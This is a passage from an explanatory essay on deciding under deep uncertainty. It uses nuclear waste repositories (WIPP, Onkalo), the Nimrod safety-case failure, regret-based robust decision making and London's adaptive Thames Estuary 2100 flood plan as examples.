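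All the doubt about the copper shell concerns the assumption. One cannon in Baltic clay is a small sample, and the repository will be warmer and deeper. In 1986 the Swedish chemist Gunnar Hultquist reported that copper corrodes even in pure water without oxygen. Most later experiments found no lasting corrosion of this kind, but in 2018 a Swedish court asked for more evidence about the canisters before it would support a repository of the same design.

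### The burst drum in New Mexico

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico opened in 1999 and holds waste from nuclear weapons production in a layer of salt about 650 metres underground. On 14 February 2014, a drum from Los Alamos National Laboratory burst there. Workers at the laboratory had mixed nitrate salts with a wheat-based cat litter to soak up liquid. A mineral absorbent would have been harmless, but the wheat reacted with the salts and heated the drum until it burst. A little plutonium and americium leaked past the ventilation filters to the surface. About twenty workers took in small amounts, and the plant received no new waste for about three years.

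The release in this accident did not contradict WIPP's long-term performance assessment, which covers only the 10,000 years after the repository is sealed. The main danger that assessment found was that someone might drill through the waste in search of oil or gas. A separate analysis dealt with accidents during operation.

However, both analyses assumed that the drums contained only what the plant's rules allowed, and several hundred other drums held a similar mixture. Cameron Tracy, Megan Dustin and Rodney Ewing argued in *Nature* in 2016 that the accident had shown how hard it is to predict failures at a repository. They wanted the government to reassess the site before sending it plutonium from dismantled weapons. Their argument is reasonable, because the assumption failed after fifteen years, even with people there to check it, and should be re-examined before anyone relies on it for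 10,000 years.

### Onkalo

Finland is closest to opening a permanent repository for spent reactor fuel. The company Posiva plans to place the fuel in bedrock about 430 metres down at Onkalo, on the west coast. According to World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*, the barriers are an iron-copper canister, a surrounding buffer of bentonite clay, more clay in the tunnels, seals and the rock.

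Several barriers are safer than one, but their failures may be linked, like those of the separately written programs discussed earlier. Swedish analysts who studied the same design identified one such link. After an ice age, very pure meltwater could wash away the clay around a canister, and sulphide in the groundwater could then reach the copper and corrode it.

For buried nuclear waste, Finnish regulators set a dose limit only for the first several thousand years. For later periods, they limit the amounts of radioactive substances that may leave the rock each year, which they can compare with natural amounts. This means they don't have to guess what people will eat in the year 100,000.

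The Finnish government granted a construction licence in 2015. World Nuclear News' *Regulator in final stages of Finnish repository licence review* reports that the operating licence review then took longer than planned, partly because the regulator, STUK, found deficiencies and inconsistencies in Posiva's material. STUK also found uncertainties in the safety case and had to assess how they affected long-term safety.

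In August 2026 the Finnish regulator STUK concluded that, on radiation and nuclear safety, there was "no obstacle to granting the facility an operating licence". The American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026) reported that the responsible ministry said a proposal could go to the government that autumn, and that Posiva hoped to be ready by the end of the year. In late August the company drilled the first hole for a spent-fuel canister, 8.4 metres deep, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository* (2026). The government makes the final decision on the licence. World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* notes that Posiva would still need to complete tests and pass an inspection by STUK. The company expects to operate the site for about a century,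 so most of the people who will seal it have not yet been born.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the British government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In his later speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he said the cause was leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

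The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the Nimrod's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that it took four years to produce and missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case had become a "tick-box" exercise. The aircraft's good record was a kind of outcome test, and it discouraged people from looking for a fault that had been there all along.

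Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases make this failure more likely because people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She thinks they should try to show how it could cause harm.

Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. He proposed calling them "risk cases", keeping them short and having the people who know the equipment write them instead of outside consultants. In December 2009 he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations in his *Nimrod Review* (2009), including a new approach to safety cases. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) addresses bias by asking those who write an argument to record every serious doubt about it and how they resolved it.

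These changes should help, and STUK's questions to Posiva suggest that a regulator with the power to refuse can get more than paperwork. It is harder to find out whether they help enough, because flaws in a repository's safety case could go unnoticed for thousands of years, whereas a crash exposed the flaws in the Nimrod's safety case soon after it was finished.

### Plans that do acceptably in many futures

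A sealed repository has to work without anyone's help, but a city can raise a flood wall later, so its advisers may not need to be right about the far future when the wall is first built.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described a method now known as robust decision making. Analysts use it to find options that do acceptably across many futures, rather than the best option for the most likely future. They run each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for conditions in which it does badly. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and run it again.

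One way to compare plans is by their regret, the difference between a plan's result and that of the best plan for the same future. Suppose a town can build a low wall, a high wall, or a low wall on foundations strong enough to support a high one. If the sea rises a lot, the town has to demolish the ordinary low wall and start again. The total costs in millions of pounds are:

| Plan | Small rise | Large rise | Largest regret |
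|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 50 | 190 | 70 |
| High wall | 120 | 120 | 70 |
| Extendable wall | 65 | 130 | 15 |

The extendable wall is never the cheapest option, but it costs at most 15 million more than the cheapest. It also has the lowest average cost if the probability of a large rise in sea level is between 20% and about 85%. Experts whose estimates of that probability differ widely within that range could therefore still agree to build it.

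Anyone can check this result by hand, and a computer could do the same for a thousand futures. The weak point is the choice of futures. If a plan does well in 900 runs out of 1,000, its chance of success is not necessarily 90%, because the analysts chose the runs. A future nobody thought of, such as a leak under the foundations, does not count against any plan. Regret also depends on which plans are in the comparison, so adding a new plan can change the ranking of the old ones.

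### Deciding in advance when to change

The extendable wall is only a good choice if someone raises it in time. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, who built the Rhine delta model discussed earlier, published a method for planning such changes in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). For each measure, planners work out the conditions under which it would stop being good enough and which measures could replace it. They also decide in advance which observations will trigger a change, so the result is a policy in the technical sense rather than a fixed plan.

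The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the work. Suppose a wall is high enough until the sea has risen by 60 centimetres, and raising the wall takes ten years. If the sea never rises by more than 1 centimetre a year, the town can safely wait until the rise reaches 50 centimetres. If it might rise by 2 centimetres a year, the town has to start at 40 centimetres. This guarantee also follows from simple arithmetic, and it requires a limit on how fast the sea can rise instead of a forecast of how high it will be in 2200.

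### The Thames plan

London has used adaptive pathways since 2012, when the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. Walls keep out ordinary high tides, and the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates, stops storm tides. These and the estuary's other defences protect 1.42 million people, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021).

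The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes. It reviews them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, as the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains. The plan fixes the height the defences must reach in each phase, but not the date of the work. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency brings the work forward.

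One important threshold is an average of 50 Thames Barrier closures a year. More closures would leave engineers too little time for maintenance, and the gates might fail when London needed them. Raising the walls upstream reduces the number of closures because the barrier can stay open during higher tides.

The first full update, in 2023, brought two deadlines forward. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the upstream walls must now be raised by 2050 instead of 2065, and the barrier's successor must be chosen by 2040 instead of 2050. The successor must still be working by 2070. The original plan favoured two options, but the review found that the costs and benefits of the options were now much closer, so the agency kept all of them open. It also corrected the expected loss of mudflats and other tidal habitat by 2105 from 1,200 hectares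 to 598.

The number of closures had not increased significantly by 2021, so an observed trend in closures did not trigger the 15-year change. Only three years had more than ten closures, although one of those had 50. The sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, had risen by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, compared with an average of 1.4 millimetres a year since 1911. If the faster rate continued, the sea would rise about 40 centimetres between 1990 and 2100. The agency plans for 115 centimetres, the figure in the highest scenario of the official climate projections.

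The agency brought the deadline forward mainly because of a new model, which Brand and Haigh describe in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*. The model simulates many possible combinations of sea level, tidal cycles, storm surges, river flows and forecasting errors, and counts the closures in each. One reason for the earlier deadline was that natural tidal cycles will produce some years with far more closures than others. Waiting for closures to increase could have left too little time to raise the walls.

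An adaptive plan therefore still depends on validating models, but the next decision requires a projection for a few decades instead of two centuries. The agency can also compare the model with new closures every winter.

The dates may change again. In August 2026, the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to its page *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Later that month, 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений* relayed a Financial Times report that London might have to replace the barrier between 2050 and 2060. Unnamed officials said that frequent use was wearing it out and hindering repairs. The account is second-hand, but it fits an earlier estimate by Ivan Haigh, who helped to build the closure model. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, he expected the barrier to last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency stopped using it against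 river floods, improved its forecasts and raised London's walls.

### When revision fails

Some harm is irreversible. Planners on the Thames can adapt to a higher sea but cannot lower it. In the emissions example, a world committed to severe impacts never recovers, so a government that waits for the evidence may be too late to prevent them. The American rules define disposal as placing waste underground with no intention of recovering it. If a future society found radioactive groundwater after 5,000 years, it could perhaps stop drinking from its wells, but it probably could not repack the canisters. Leaving a repository open for longer would postpone this problem, but people would have to keep guarding it and could have accidents like the one at WIPP.

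A signal may also come too late. The agency has to choose the barrier's successor 30 years before it is needed. In that time, the sea would rise by 11 centimetres at the recent rate, but by 60 centimetres at 2 centimetres a year. If an Antarctic ice sheet began to collapse in 2045, the agency would already have made its choice, and it might need years of tide measurements to tell the faster rise from natural variation.

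Planners can prepare for a late signal by keeping more options open, but this costs money. Until it chooses, the Environment Agency needs rights to land for every option, including possible barrier sites in two stretches of the river, though the city will probably use only one of the sites. The agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* notes that demand for land in the estuary is very high.

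Finally, later decision makers may not keep to the plan. Organisations and landowners other than the agency maintain 88% of the estuary's fixed defences. In London, an 1879 act lets the agency have the work done and charge the owners, but it has no such express power elsewhere. The plan's advisers asked the government to give it legal force in planning decisions and to find long-term funding, according to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*.

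A small chance of neglect can reverse a recommendation. In the example of the three walls, suppose a large rise has a probability of one half and a flood would cost the town a billion pounds. If a later council is certain to raise the extendable wall in time, its average cost is 97.5 million pounds, compared with 120 million for the high wall. The high wall is better if, after a large rise, there is more than about a 5% chance that the council fails to raise the extendable wall and the town floods as a result. An adviser who recommends the extendable wall therefore has to estimate how likely a future council is to raise it.
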